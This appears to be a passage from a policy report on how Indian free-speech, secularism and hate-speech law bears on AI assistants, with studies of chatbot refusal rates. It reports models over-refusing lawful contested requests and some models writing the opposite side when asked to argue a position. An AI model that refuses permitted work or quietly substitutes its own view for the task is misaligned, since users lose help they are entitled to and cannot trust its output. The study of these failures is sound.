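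In *Cricket Association of Bengal* (1995), the association had sold the television rights for a tournament to a foreign company, and the government, which held a legal monopoly on broadcasting, obstructed the transmission. The Supreme Court held that freedom of speech includes the rights to broadcast and to receive information. Because airwaves are scarce public property, the state may regulate them, but it may not monopolize them. The Court told the central government to set up an independent public authority, representing all sections of society, to control their use. In a concurring opinion, Justice B.P. Jeevan Reddy argued that citizens need a diversity of views to form their own judgments, and that no monopoly, state or private, can supply it.

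A language model doesn't use up a frequency, and Indians can choose among many assistants, so the analogy is weak for now. It would become stronger if a government assistant were the only practical way to apply for a pension or read an official order in one's own language. The analogy also bears on subsidies, because specialised chips are scarce and the state decides which developers get them cheaply. A government that gave computing only to developers who shared its view of history would be using its control of a public resource much as it once used its control of the airwaves. The Court's remedy is also relevant because it moved the decision from ministers to an independent body.

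In 2015, in a case brought by the campaign group Common Cause, the Supreme Court approved guidelines for government advertising at public expense. Advertisements must concern the government's responsibilities, be objective and fair, and not promote the political interests of the ruling party. A ministry's chatbot isn't an advertisement, but it also speaks to the public in the government's name and at public expense. A chatbot that described the government's own record with pride would probably violate these principles, though one that followed the Indus instruction to be proud of India would not necessarily do so.

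### The government as judge of truth

A 2024 Bombay High Court ruling comes closest to addressing whether the state may decide what is true. It concerned a rule, issued in April 2023, on online statements about "any business of the Central Government". If a government-appointed fact-check unit labelled such a statement "fake or false or misleading", platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host it. A platform that left it up risked losing its protection from liability for users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and an association of magazines challenged the rule.

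Two judges heard the case and disagreed. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*, Justice Gautam Patel thought that "misleading" was "entirely subjective" and that platforms would comply out of fear, leaving the government as the final arbiter of whether anyone could express an opposing view. Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld the rule. She thought that it did not cover satire, criticism or opinion, that it was unfair to assume the unit's members were biased merely because the government had appointed them, and that anyone aggrieved could go to court, where a judge would make the final decision.

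Justice Chandurkar broke the tie in September 2024, siding with Patel. Falsity is not one of the eight grounds, and in the view of the Bombay High Court's majority, the right to free speech does not include a "right to the truth" that the state may enforce by removing what it considers untrue. The rule also made the government a judge in its own cause, because a unit it had set up would decide whether statements it objected to were false. The chance to challenge that decision later in court was not an adequate safeguard. The rule did not define its key terms, and it did not apply to the same statement in a printed newspaper.

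The central government appealed, and on 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the judgment, as reported in The Wire's *Apex Court Urges Balance, Union Govt Says No Intention to Curb Comedy*. When lawyers asked who would staff such a unit, the government's lawyer, Tushar Mehta, replied, "When we see it, we know it is fake". But the chief justice worried about the harm false content could do to people and the nation, and called for clear guidelines, so a more careful rule might have a better chance. The Court does not appear to have decided the appeal yet.

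The judgment limits the government's power to make others remove speech, but it does not prevent the government from publishing corrections. The Press Information Bureau still does so. A Delhi High Court (2026) order mentions a public clarification that the bureau's fact-check unit issued on 10 June 2026 about social media claims concerning a minister's visit.

This distinction applies to language models too. If the government ordered every assistant in India to treat its unit's findings as true, the case would be very close to Kamra's. If a ministry's own chatbot tells a user that a rumour about ration cards is false, the ministry is only doing what the bureau does. A subsidy that required a company's model to follow the unit's findings would be harder to classify, because the company could refuse the money. But a start-up that depends on subsidised chips might find it as hard to turn the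 money down as the platforms would have found it to ignore the unit.

The objection to judging one's own cause seems relevant even where the holding doesn't apply. When someone asks a government-deployed assistant whether the government caused a disaster or broke a promise, whoever wrote the assistant's instructions has partly decided the answer. Gokhale's reply, that the courts can correct abuses, is less convincing here than it was for the fact-check unit. When a platform removes a post, someone can challenge the decision, but an answer slightly flattering to the government reaches one user, who probably won't know there is anything to complain about.

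### How a secular state may speak about religion

The Constitution does not generally bar the state from dealing with religion. Article 25 gives all persons freedom of conscience and the right to profess, practise and propagate a religion, subject to public order, morality, health and the other fundamental rights. It also allows the state to regulate secular activities connected with religion and to pursue social reform, such as by opening Hindu temples to all castes. Article 26 lets religious denominations manage their own religious affairs. Article 27 forbids taxes whose proceeds are specifically set aside to promote a particular religion. Article 28 bars religious instruction in schools that the state wholly funds, with an exception for some older endowments.

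Articles 27 and 28 offer limited help to someone who objects to a state-backed model's religious content. A taxpayer who used Article 27 to challenge BharatGen's reliance on DharmaWiki, a Hindu source, would probably lose, because the money came from general revenue. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a subsidy for Muslims travelling to Mecca because only a small part of the taxes went to it. Article 28 applies to educational institutions, so it would cover an AI tutor in a government school but not a pensions chatbot.

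*Aruna Roy* (2002) is the most useful case on how such a tutor might speak. The activist Aruna Roy and others challenged a national school curriculum that proposed to teach children about the country's religions, arguing that it breached Article 28 and the secular character of the state. The Supreme Court upheld the curriculum because it distinguished the study of religions from religious instruction, which teaches a faith's rituals and doctrines in order to bring pupils into it. Justice D.M. Dharmadhikari warned that the line between the two was thin and that schools would need to take care not to cross it.

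A model can respect that line partly by attributing religious claims to the people who believe them. "Christians believe that Jesus rose from the dead" is information about a religion, while "Jesus rose from the dead" is a statement of faith. A government-deployed assistant should use the first form for every religion. If it described one tradition's miracles as beliefs and another's as history, it would be taking sides, even if each sentence sounded respectful. Developers could test for this by asking the same questions about the sacred stories of several faiths.

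The wider principle, that the state has no religion of its own, comes from *S.R. Bommai* (1994). After the demolition of the Babri mosque, the central government dismissed three state governments run by the Bharatiya Janata Party, the Hindu nationalist party whose leaders had backed the campaign for a temple on the site. A nine-judge bench upheld the dismissals and held that secularism is part of the Constitution's "basic structure", which even an amendment cannot remove. Several of the judges described secularism as equal treatment of all religions, which requires more than tolerance. The case was about dismissing governments, so it is only indirect authority on what the state may say. But it does mean that "Indian values" in a government model's specification cannot lawfully mean the values of one faith.

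Citizens do not have to affirm the state's values. In *Bijoe Emmanuel* (1986), a school in Kerala had expelled three Jehovah's Witness children who stood respectfully for the national anthem but did not sing it, because their faith forbade it. The Supreme Court ordered the school to take them back because no law required anyone to sing, the education department's instructions did not have the force of law, and the right to speak includes a right to remain silent. The judges asked only whether the children held their belief genuinely and conscientiously, not whether it was reasonable or how many other believers shared it. A government school's writing aid would raise much the same problem if it added a patriotic sentence to a pupil's essay and would not remove it.

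Rajeev Bhargava, an Indian political theorist, gives the best-known account of what these rules have in common. Under strict separation, which he associates mainly with the United States, the state as far as possible neither helps nor hinders religion. Bhargava argues that India instead keeps a "principled distance". The state may involve itself with religion or stay out, and may even treat two religions differently, depending on which course better serves values such as freedom, equality and peace between communities. For example, when the state opens temples to lower castes, it interferes with Hindu practice in particular, but it does so for the sake of equality, which it owes to everyone.

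Under strict separation, a ministry's assistant would probably refuse most religious questions. Principled distance allows it to explain a fast or give the dates of a pilgrimage, and to state plainly that excluding people from a temple because of their caste is illegal. Critics reply that the idea depends mostly on the word "principled", and that a government can nearly always find a principle for interfering with a faith it dislikes. Hindu nationalists have long complained that the state reformed Hindu family law in the 1950s but left Muslim family law largely alone. Muslims could make the opposite complaint about more recent reforms. Principled distance would be more useful for a behaviour specification if the specification's writers had to record the reason for each difference in treatment and check whether they would accept the same reason against their own religion.

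### Does my religion require this practice?

In the third test request, a Muslim student asks a public examination board's assistant whether her religion requires her to wear a headscarf, because she has heard that invigilators may tell her to take it off. Indian courts have an unusual way of dealing with this question.

Under the essential-practices doctrine, the Constitution protects a religious practice only if judges find it essential to the religion. In *Shirur Mutt* (1954), a case about a Hindu monastery, the Supreme Court distinguished religious from secular matters mainly by looking to the religion's own doctrines. Bakshi (2026), in *Sabarimala Reference*, traces the stricter version of the doctrine to *Durgah Committee* (1961), a case about a Muslim shrine, where the Court limited protection to practices that were "essential and integral". That remark was not necessary to the decision,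 but later judges turned it into a test.

The results can be odd. In 2004 the Supreme Court considered whether members of Ananda Marga, a religious order founded in 1955, had a right to perform a dance with skulls and knives in public processions. Their founder had prescribed the dance only in 1966, though the order's scripture came to require it. Two of the three judges concluded that the dance could not be essential, since the faith had existed for eleven years without it. On that reasoning, a religion's core is more or less fixed when it is founded, and its living leaders cannot add to it.

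The doctrine has a reasonable purpose. If courts protected everything that anyone called religious, a temple could defend caste exclusion as a matter of faith. The doctrine's critics accept that the state must sometimes override a religious practice, but they want judges to say so openly and explain which public interest outweighs it, without first deciding what the religion teaches. *Bijoe Emmanuel* points towards that approach, because the Court asked only whether the belief was sincere.

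The Supreme Court may soon change the essential-practices test. In 2018 it ruled by four votes to one that the Sabarimala temple in Kerala must admit women aged 10 to 50, whom it had excluded. Justice Indu Malhotra dissented, arguing that courts should generally leave believers to decide what is essential to their faith. In 2019 the Court sent seven broader questions about religious freedom to a larger bench. When nine judges began hearing arguments in April 2026, the government's lawyer urged them to move away from the test, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Sabarimala Reference*. The hearings ended on 14 May, and the judges had not ruled by late November. One of them hinted that the decision might come before the Court's Christmas break begins on 18 December, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*.

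The Court's answer in the Sabarimala case will matter beyond one temple. In September the Court suggested that a challenge to Muslim inheritance rules, which give women smaller shares than men, should wait for that verdict, according to Hindustan Times' *Muslim inheritance challenge may hinge on Sabarimala verdict* (2026).

Until then, the examination board's assistant could respond to the student in three ways.

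The assistant could decline and refer her to a religious scholar. This keeps the state out of theology, and an assistant that knows little about a small sect may have to decline. But the student asked because a public office has power over her, and a refusal leaves her no better prepared for the invigilator. Under a blanket rule against such questions, users also couldn't learn about settled law. Under an explanatory note to Article 25, wearing and carrying a kirpan, the Sikh ceremonial blade, counts as part of professing the Sikh religion, and a Sikh user should be able to learn that from a government website.

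Indian courts disagree about whether the headscarf is essential to Islam, so the model has no single judicial view to give. The Indus instructions lean towards giving the courts' view, which would be right for most legal questions. In 2016 the Kerala High Court treated head covering as an essential practice for Muslim women and allowed a candidate to wear a headscarf in a medical entrance test if she arrived early to be searched. In 2022 the Karnataka High Court, in a case about school uniforms, held that the headscarf was not essential to Islam. Two Supreme Court judges heard the appeal later that year and split. One of them, Sudhanshu Dhulia, relied on *Bijoe Emmanuel* and thought that the lower court had not needed to ask what was essential.

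Even a unanimous ruling would establish only what the Constitution protects, and would not answer the student's question of whether her religion requires a headscarf. If a state's assistant relied on the ruling to tell her "your religion does not require a headscarf", it would be telling a believer what God asks of her solely on the authority of a legal judgment.

Or it could report the views within the faith, saying who holds them. This is the best basis for an answer, though it is harder to do well. Someone has to choose which schools and scholars to include, and a model trained on more material about one religion will describe that religion's disagreements in finer detail. Majority opinion within a faith deserves mention but shouldn't crowd out a minority sect, whose members may be the ones asking. The assistant should also begin with the rule that the student actually has to follow, because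 often she won't need the theology. For an examination that permits religious dress, it might reply:

> You can wear a headscarf in this examination. You don't have to show that your religion requires it, but you're asked to arrive early so that staff can check it. The traditional schools of Islamic law hold that women should cover their hair in public. Some modern Muslim scholars read the relevant Quranic verses as calling for modest dress without requiring a headscarf. Indian courts have disagreed about whether the Constitution protects the practice. Their rulings are about your legal rights, not what you should believe.

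A devout reader may feel that the reply gives too much space to the modern scholars, and a secular one may wonder why a public office is discussing scripture. The examination board could address the secular reader's objection by including the religious part only when the user asks for it, as this student did.

A wrong answer about the examination rule would do more damage than a clumsy one about theology. In *Kaushal Kishor*, which arose after a minister in Uttar Pradesh dismissed a gang rape as a political conspiracy, the Court held that a minister's statement alone does not normally give a citizen a claim against the state, but that harm caused by officials acting on it may. By analogy, an assistant's mistaken reply might have no legal effect if nobody acted on it. If an invigilator relied on it to turn the student away, the student would have a much stronger case, and the board could hardly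 defend itself by blaming the software.

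## Indian law on communal speech, and what a refusal rule can take from it

In India, speech is "communal" when it concerns relations between religious, caste or ethnic communities and may stir hostility between them. Some of it is a crime, so a developer deciding what a model should refuse might reasonably start with the criminal law. Parliament enacted it, anyone can read it, and it applies to every faith. But the offences are worded broadly, and the police often act on that broad wording even though the Supreme Court mostly reads it narrowly.

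### Three offences

The current criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, took effect on 1 July 2024 (India Code, *The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*, 2023). It replaced the Penal Code of 1860, so most of the case law uses the old code's section numbers. The wording of these three offences hardly changed.

| Section | Replaced | Intention | Target | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196, promoting enmity | 153A | Missing from the main clause, but courts require it | Relations between religious, racial, language or regional groups, castes or communities | An attempt to promote ill-will is enough; a separate clause covers acts likely to disturb public tranquillity |
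| 299, insulting religion | 295A | "Deliberate and malicious" | The religion or beliefs of a class of citizens | None beyond the insult or attempted insult |
| 353, public mischief | 505 | Intent, or likely effect alone | Mainly the public, or one community in relation to another | Alarm that may lead to an offence, incitement against a community, or enmity spread by rumour |

Each offence carries up to three years in prison. Sections 196 and 353 allow up to five years if the offender speaks in a place of worship or at a religious gathering.

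Section 196 protects relations between groups. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that the speech must involve at least two communities, so a crude joke about a god would normally fall under section 299, if it is an offence at all.

Section 299 comes from a 1927 law. A Lahore publisher had printed a pamphlet mocking the Prophet Muhammad's marriages, and the High Court there acquitted him because the existing offence did not cover attacks on a dead religious leader. After protests, the colonial legislature made it a crime to insult religion itself.

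Section 353 deals largely with rumours. Like one clause of section 196, its wording allows conviction for a statement's likely effect, even if the speaker did not intend that effect. It exempts people who had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true and shared it in good faith. Someone who knows that Christians have not poisoned the village well, but asks a model to write a news report saying they have, would have no such defence after publishing it.

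### How the courts have read them

In 1957, five Supreme Court judges upheld the offence of insulting religion now in section 299. Ramji Lal Modi, who edited a cow-protection magazine, had been convicted over an article that offended Muslims. He argued that the offence was unconstitutional because an insult to religion need not lead to disorder. The judges held that it covered only an aggravated kind of insult, which by its nature tended to disturb public order, and that it excluded careless or unwitting insults. Prosecutors therefore had to prove intent, but did not have to show that disorder was likely in the particular case.

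In *Rangarajan* (1989), the Court demanded a much closer link between speech and disorder. The Madras High Court had revoked the certificate of a Tamil film that criticised caste quotas, and the state government warned of violence if cinemas showed it. The Supreme Court restored the certificate, holding that the danger must not be remote or far-fetched and that the words must be bound up with that danger like a "spark in a powder keg".

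In *Shreya Singhal* (2015), India's Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or annoying messages online. In 2012 the police had used it to arrest two young women near Mumbai, one for a Facebook post questioning the city's shutdown after a politician's death and the other for liking the post. PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit that studies Indian legislation, explains in *The Telangana Hate Speech and Hate Crimes (Prevention) Bill, 2026* that the Court protected discussion and advocacy and allowed restrictions only when speech reaches the point of incitement.

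The Court refused to end the criminal cases against Amish Devgan, a television anchor. In a 2020 debate he had called Moinuddin Chishti, a medieval Sufi saint whom many Hindus also revere, a robber. He apologised and said he had meant a different historical figure. The Court held that judges should consider the speaker, the audience and the likely harm as well as the words, and that influential people have a greater duty to be careful. It did not decide whether Devgan was guilty.

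The most recent of these cases began when Imran Pratapgarhi, an opposition member of parliament, posted a 46-second video of a mass wedding in Gujarat with an Urdu poem playing in the background. The poem promised to meet injustice with love and warned a "throne" that the speakers would bury their dead happily. A complainant said the poem set communities against each other, and the police opened a case under sections 196 and 299, among others. In *Imran Pratapgadhi versus State of Gujarat and Anr* (2025), two judges of the Supreme Court of India ended the case, pointing out that the poem did not mention any religion, caste or language.

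(Ordered to identify the poem's author, Pratapgarhi had submitted a screenshot from ChatGPT and named two famous poets as candidates. The government's lawyer said that both were wrong.)

The court confirmed that section 196 requires intention. It also said that judges must measure the effect of words by the standards of "reasonable, strong-minded, firm and courageous individuals", a test from a 1946 ruling on sedition, and not by those of people who feel threatened by every criticism. When a complaint rests on words alone and the maximum sentence is at least three but under seven years, the police should normally make a preliminary inquiry before opening a case.

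*Poems & FIRs* (Rastogi, 2026) asks who this strong-minded person is supposed to be. The question matters in India because the same words reach people in very different positions. A slogan that a Hindu shopkeeper can shrug off may frighten a Muslim family who had a riot on their street last year, and being afraid wouldn't make them weak-minded. The test works best if the imagined listener is firm but knows what has happened to the people the words are about.

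Two-judge benches decided both Devgan's case and Pratapgarhi's, so neither ruling overrides the other, and neither can displace the five-judge decision of 1957. A lower court that prefers a broad reading can still find support for it. A suspect can also suffer before any court rules. The comedian Munawar Faruqui spent more than a month in jail in 2021 over jokes about Hindu gods that he had reportedly not told at the show where the police arrested him.

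### New bills in the states

No Indian state appears to have a general hate-speech law in force yet. Karnataka's legislature passed one in December 2025, but the governor sent it to the president, objecting in part that its definition of hate speech was broad and vague (The News Minute, *Karnataka Governor withholds assent on Hate Speech Bill, sends for Presidential assent*). The central home ministry has since advised that existing law covers most of the problem. A nearly identical bill in Telangana is with a legislative committee, and the state's main opposition party wants the government to withdraw it (The News Minute, *BRS seeks withdrawal of Telangana's anti-hate speech bill*). In Odisha, a law commission has recommended a similar text.

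The Telangana bill would punish public expression intended to cause injury, disharmony or ill-will out of bias on grounds that include religion, caste, language, disability and sexual orientation. A first offence would carry one to seven years in prison. The bill covers expression against "a living or dead person", which could include a saint. PRS Legislative Research notes that the bill's borrowed definition of "injury" extends to reputation. Art, literature and scholarship would be exempt only if someone shows that publication was for the public good. Organisations would be liable too, and their managers could escape punishment only by proving that they did not know of the offence or had taken proper care. A company running an assistant under this law would have a strong incentive to refuse anything doubtful.

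Karnataka is planning a separate law against insults to Kannada culture and the state anthem. As of 3 December, the cabinet had not decided which acts to punish, according to Hindustan Times' *'Insult' to Kannada culture, state anthem in Karnataka could attract criminal penalties* (2026).

### Ministers and chatbots

Judges have not yet applied any of these offences to a chatbot's answer, but ministers have told companies that certain answers were illegal. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. It replied that he had pursued policies that some experts described as fascist, and gave reasons. It was more guarded when asked the same about Donald Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer about Modi broke the rules for online intermediaries and several provisions of the criminal law.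 Google said it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

The user had a reasonable complaint about uneven treatment. The minister's legal claim was much weaker, because none of the three offences covers criticism of a prime minister as such, and embarrassment to the government is not a permitted ground for restricting speech.

On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-ups protested, and Chandrasekhar said the requirement was meant for large platforms. On 15 March a revised advisory dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label such models as fallible. Between the two advisories, the Supreme Court cleared a college teacher in Maharashtra who had called the day Kashmir lost its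 special status a "black day", and held that every citizen may criticise such decisions. Google, meanwhile, began restricting Gemini's answers about elections, in India and elsewhere, and called this a precaution.

The dispute over Grok a year later went differently. In March 2025 Grok, which answers users publicly on the social network X, began replying to Indians with Hindi slang and abuse, and with blunt opinions about Modi and his rivals. The ministry asked X why, but reportedly sent no formal notice. Sangeeta Mahapatra, in Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' report, calls India's approach "regulation-on-the-go", because policy reacts to events instead of preparing for them. Under this approach, how a minister reacts probably matters as much to a company as the text of any statute.

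Since the government amended the intermediary rules in February 2026, platforms have had three hours, down from 36, to remove material after a court order or an authorised official's notice. The amendment also requires labels on realistic synthetic audio and video, though not on ordinary text. Three hours leaves a lawyer little time to consider whether a satirical video is lawful. The deadline is also poorly suited to a chatbot, because the model writes a new answer for each user and the company cannot take that answer down. The company would have to change the system prompt or add a filter, which would affect everyone who asks about the subject.

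### What the statute can't supply

It would not work well for a developer to try to avoid all this by writing the three offences into the behaviour specification and telling the model to refuse whatever they prohibit.

The offences are mainly about words that reach other people. A court has the finished text and knows where it appeared and who read it, but the model has to decide whether to write the text at all, often from a one-line request. The user may never show the draft to anyone.

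Intention is an even greater problem. "List the insults people use against Dalits" (the castes that others once treated as untouchable) might come from a teacher preparing a class on caste, a lawyer drafting a complaint, or someone planning to abuse a neighbour. The user can explain the purpose, but may lie. A model told to refuse malicious requests will have to guess, and it may treat words such as "mosque", "cow" and "caste" as signs of malice.

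A filter with a low error rate can also block many innocent requests. Suppose an assistant receives a million requests about religion and community in a month, and one in a thousand comes from someone who wants to stir up hatred. A filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the rest will stop 900 malicious requests and 49,950 innocent ones, or about 55 innocent requests for every malicious one. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever malicious requests are rare. Refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal. People wrongly accused by the police can at least ask a judge to end the case, but users wrongly refused by a model usually give up or try another assistant.

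But scale is also a reason for caution. Someone who wants to spread the rumour about the poisoned well could ask a model for a hundred versions of it in ten languages, and spread them long before the police could respond. For invented reports of communal crimes and for calls to violence, a model's threshold for refusing should probably be lower than a court's threshold for convicting.

A refusal rule can usefully take from the law its attention to features visible in the text. The model can check whether the words attack people or a belief, whether they urge anyone to do something, and whether they present an invented event as news. It can read the whole request rather than react to one word, and it can imagine a firm, well-informed reader instead of the most easily offended one.

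### Rewarding threats

A developer whose model refuses whatever may cause trouble will learn what causes trouble from complaints, police cases and threats. The model will then refuse to mock communities whose organisations threaten violence but agree to mock those that put up with mockery peacefully, and other groups will notice that threats work.

In January 2004 a mob wrecked the Bhandarkar Oriental Research Institute in Pune. The institute had helped James Laine, an American scholar, with a book on the seventeenth-century king Shivaji, in which he reported a joke about who the king's father was. The Maharashtra government prosecuted the people behind the book as well as the attackers. The Supreme Court ended the case against the publisher in 2007, long after the publisher had withdrawn the book in India.

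The Supreme Court had said in *Rangarajan* that suppressing a film because of threatened violence would be "a surrender to blackmail and intimidation". In Pratapgarhi's case, the Gujarat High Court had cited hostile replies to his post as a sign that it disturbed social harmony. On that reasoning, a poem could become illegal because people reacted angrily to it. The Supreme Court rejected the High Court's conclusion and quoted with approval a 2001 ruling, on a play about Gandhi's assassin, that popular perceptions cannot override constitutional freedoms. A developer who trained a model to refuse whatever most raters found offensive would make popular perception the test for refusal.

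Defenders of caution can reply that a software company has no police force to contain a riot. If a verse sets one off, people may die, whereas refusing to write it leaves a college magazine with half a page to fill. This objection is serious, and it justifies temporary, local restraint. During an outbreak of violence, an assistant could decline to write slogans or unverified reports about the communities involved. But the objection doesn't justify refusing a whole subject for years because someone once threatened to riot over it.

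The reply is least convincing for a government-deployed assistant, because the government has police. Tamil Nadu argued in 1989 that it could not control a hostile audience, and the Supreme Court answered that the state had a duty to protect lawful expression.

The objection does not apply to every refusal. When a user asks for a slogan telling a minority to leave town, the user is threatening disorder, so a refusal does not reward anyone for making threats.

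### What chatbots refused in 2025

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), writing for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, measured how often chatbots refuse lawful but contested requests. Between 26 August and 10 September 2025, they sent the same 64 prompts to eight models. In 24 prompts they asked for the arguments behind a position, and in 40 they asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The subjects included reparations for slavery, transgender athletes, the status of Taiwan, and who was to blame for the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments.

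| Model | Arguments accepted | Posts accepted | All prompts | Same company, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
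| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | |

Most models would explain a position that they would not help a user promote. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the arguments for a position every time but wrote only 58 per cent of the posts promoting one. This is roughly the difference between discussion and advocacy, and *Shreya Singhal* protects both.

Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments at all, and every refusal concerned a subject that is sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. This is strong evidence that a government's sensitivities can affect what a model refuses, even for users in other countries.

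In a companion chapter, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University looked for less obvious kinds of refusal. They had models turn 50 headlines from American news sites into 264 questions, then asked four models to argue both "yes" and "no", in a direct answer and in a social media post. No model refused outright. But when asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote one arguing "yes" 22 per cent of the time. Grok did so 6 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 per cent. GPT-4o also judged which side each post took, including its own posts, and agreed with people about 89 per cent of the time. Errors in its judgements could therefore explain most of the two lower figures, but probably not most of the 22 per cent. Some of the switches were hard to object to. For example, a model asked to argue that event organisers need not put safety first argued that they should.

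The two studies probably differ on outright refusals because the think tank deliberately chose controversial prompts, whereas many headlines are not controversial. Both studies have weaknesses when applied to India. The think tank tested only in English and sent each prompt once, and the Princeton questions came from American news. None of the think tank's listed examples is a dispute between Indian communities. Newer models have replaced those in the table, and the think tank does not appear to have repeated the test on them. The large gains between 2024 and 2025 suggest that the scores would be different now, and show that refusal rates depend heavily on developers' choices.

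### Write a comic verse about a sacred figure for a college magazine

A verse for publication is more like a Facebook post than a list of arguments, so it is the kind of request that several of these models treated cautiously. The right response depends on which verse the student wants.

Suppose it is an affectionate one about the child Krishna, who steals butter and denies it. Hindus have enjoyed this joke for centuries, and a famous song attributed to the poet Surdas has Krishna protesting his innocence to his mother. No court applying *Ramji Lal Modi* could find malice in it. A cautious model might still see "comic" next to the name of a god and offer a respectful poem about Krishna's wisdom. The student would lose a harmless poem and learn that the assistant thinks of her religion as a hazard. It could simply write:

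> "I never touched it," Krishna swore,
> his hands behind him, looking hurt.
> His mother, who'd heard that before,
> just pointed at his buttered shirt.

The same request about the Prophet Muhammad needs more thought, because many Muslims regard comic treatment of him as disrespectful even when the writer means well. But Muslim tradition does record him joking. In one story he tells an old woman that no old women enter paradise, then explains that God will make her young again first. A verse that retold this story warmly would fulfil the request and respect the tradition. For both figures, the model should write the affectionate verse with humour that believers would recognise, although the two poems will differ in tone.

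Satire of clergy is also fairly safe legally. A verse about a priest who charges extra for faster blessings mocks a profession, not a religion, and it doesn't set one community against another. The fifteenth-century poet Kabir mocked both Brahmins and mullahs, and Indian schoolchildren still learn his couplets. A cautious model tends to soften such a verse by making the priest a misunderstood figure. This protects those who hold power within a religion and mostly harms believers, who have the most reason to complain about their own clergy. If the verse accused a real, living priest of theft, the model should ask what the accusation is based on, since it could be defamatory.

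Mockery of the sacred figure is the hardest variant. Section 299 might apply if the verse was deliberately and maliciously insulting, but a court's finding is hard to predict. A business magazine's cover once depicted the cricketer M.S. Dhoni as the god Vishnu, holding advertisers' products. In 2017 the Supreme Court ended a case against him over the cover because nobody had intended to outrage anyone. A student who wrote that a prophet was a fraud could not so easily argue that she lacked such intent, and the police might arrest her before a court considered the question.

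A cautious model refuses all irreverent verse about religion. That rule can treat every faith equally and still favour believers, because it protects them from ridicule while denying atheists and people who have left a religion help in expressing their views. Those who are denied help could reasonably say the rule is not viewpoint-neutral. A private company's assistant should be willing to write irreverent verse about a sacred story or a doctrine, and to mention that publishing it in India carries a legal risk. It could decline sexual or scatological abuse of a sacred figure, which adds little to the criticism and is more likely to look malicious.

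A public university's writing aid could follow the same rule, provided that it applied the rule equally to every religion. The university's staff could check this by requesting equally irreverent verses about Krishna, Muhammad, Jesus and Guru Nanak, the founder of Sikhism, and comparing the refusals. But a ministry's assistant that speaks for the government shouldn't mock anyone's religion, and it can decline such requests because writing comic verse isn't its job.

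The student might instead want a rhyming slogan telling people not to buy from Muslim shopkeepers. This fits section 196 closely because it targets people for their religion and urges others to act against them. A firm, well-informed reader would take it as seriously as a nervous one would. The model should refuse, and almost nothing of value is lost if it does. It can still help the student argue about a policy, such as how the state licenses street traders.

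However, the rule should not depend on whether a slogan names a community. In 2018 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, posed in India with a poster that read "Smash Brahminical patriarchy". Many Brahmins took it as an attack on them, while the activists who supported it said it was about a caste hierarchy and its treatment of women. The activists' reading is more natural, since the slogan names a system and urges nobody to harm or avoid Brahmins. A model that refused it would block an argument that opponents of caste have made for more than a century.

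Finally, a history student may ask for the slogans that mobs shouted in Delhi in 1984, for an article in the same magazine. Witnesses remembered "blood for blood". Quoting this to document a massacre shows no intention to promote hatred, and courts regularly do the same. The Supreme Court of India printed Pratapgarhi's poem in full, in Urdu and in English, before ruling on it. But a filter that matches words treats the slogan the same way whether a rioter or a historian typed it. The model should give the slogan and say who reported hearing it and what happened afterwards. If the user then asks for an updated version to chant at a rally next week, the model should refuse.

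## Many languages: how values and refusals change with the language of the question

A public assistant may respond differently to the same question in Tamil and in Hindi. It may refuse in one language and answer in the other, or describe a caste or a riot differently in each. Some of these differences are defects that better training would remove. Others could reflect real disagreement between communities, and then someone has to decide whether the assistant should follow each community's norms or apply one rule to all.

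### Do Indian models have Indian values?

Officials support Indian models partly because they expect these models to reflect Indian values. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Culturally Distant*, tested that expectation on five Indian and five global models. Their latest version, retitled *Fluent but Foreign*, covers six of each and adds Sarvam-M, which Sarvam made by further training a model from the French company Mistral. Sarvam-M is older and much smaller than the model behind Indus.

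Two of the four tests concerned values. The first used ten questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important God is in one's life, to place each model on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The second used 94 opinion-poll questions on which Indians and Americans differ. The other two tests concerned Indian and American practices, with 66 questions about customs and 71 about etiquette.

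When the questions were in English and did not mention India, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States was. Sarvam-M was closer to India with some other prompts, but the Mistral model it was built on was closer still.

For the opinion questions, the researchers compared the share of people who chose each option with the probability that the model gave it. They defined similarity (Sim) as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They then calculated each model's tilt:

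> tilt = [Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)] ÷ [1 − Sim(India, US)]

The divisor is the distance between the two countries' opinions. A model cannot be closer to one country than to the other by more than that distance, so the tilt runs from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). If a model is 0.1 closer to American opinion and the countries' similarity on that question is 0.6, the distance is 0.4 and the tilt is −0.25. If the similarity is 0.1, the distance is 0.9 and the tilt is −0.11.

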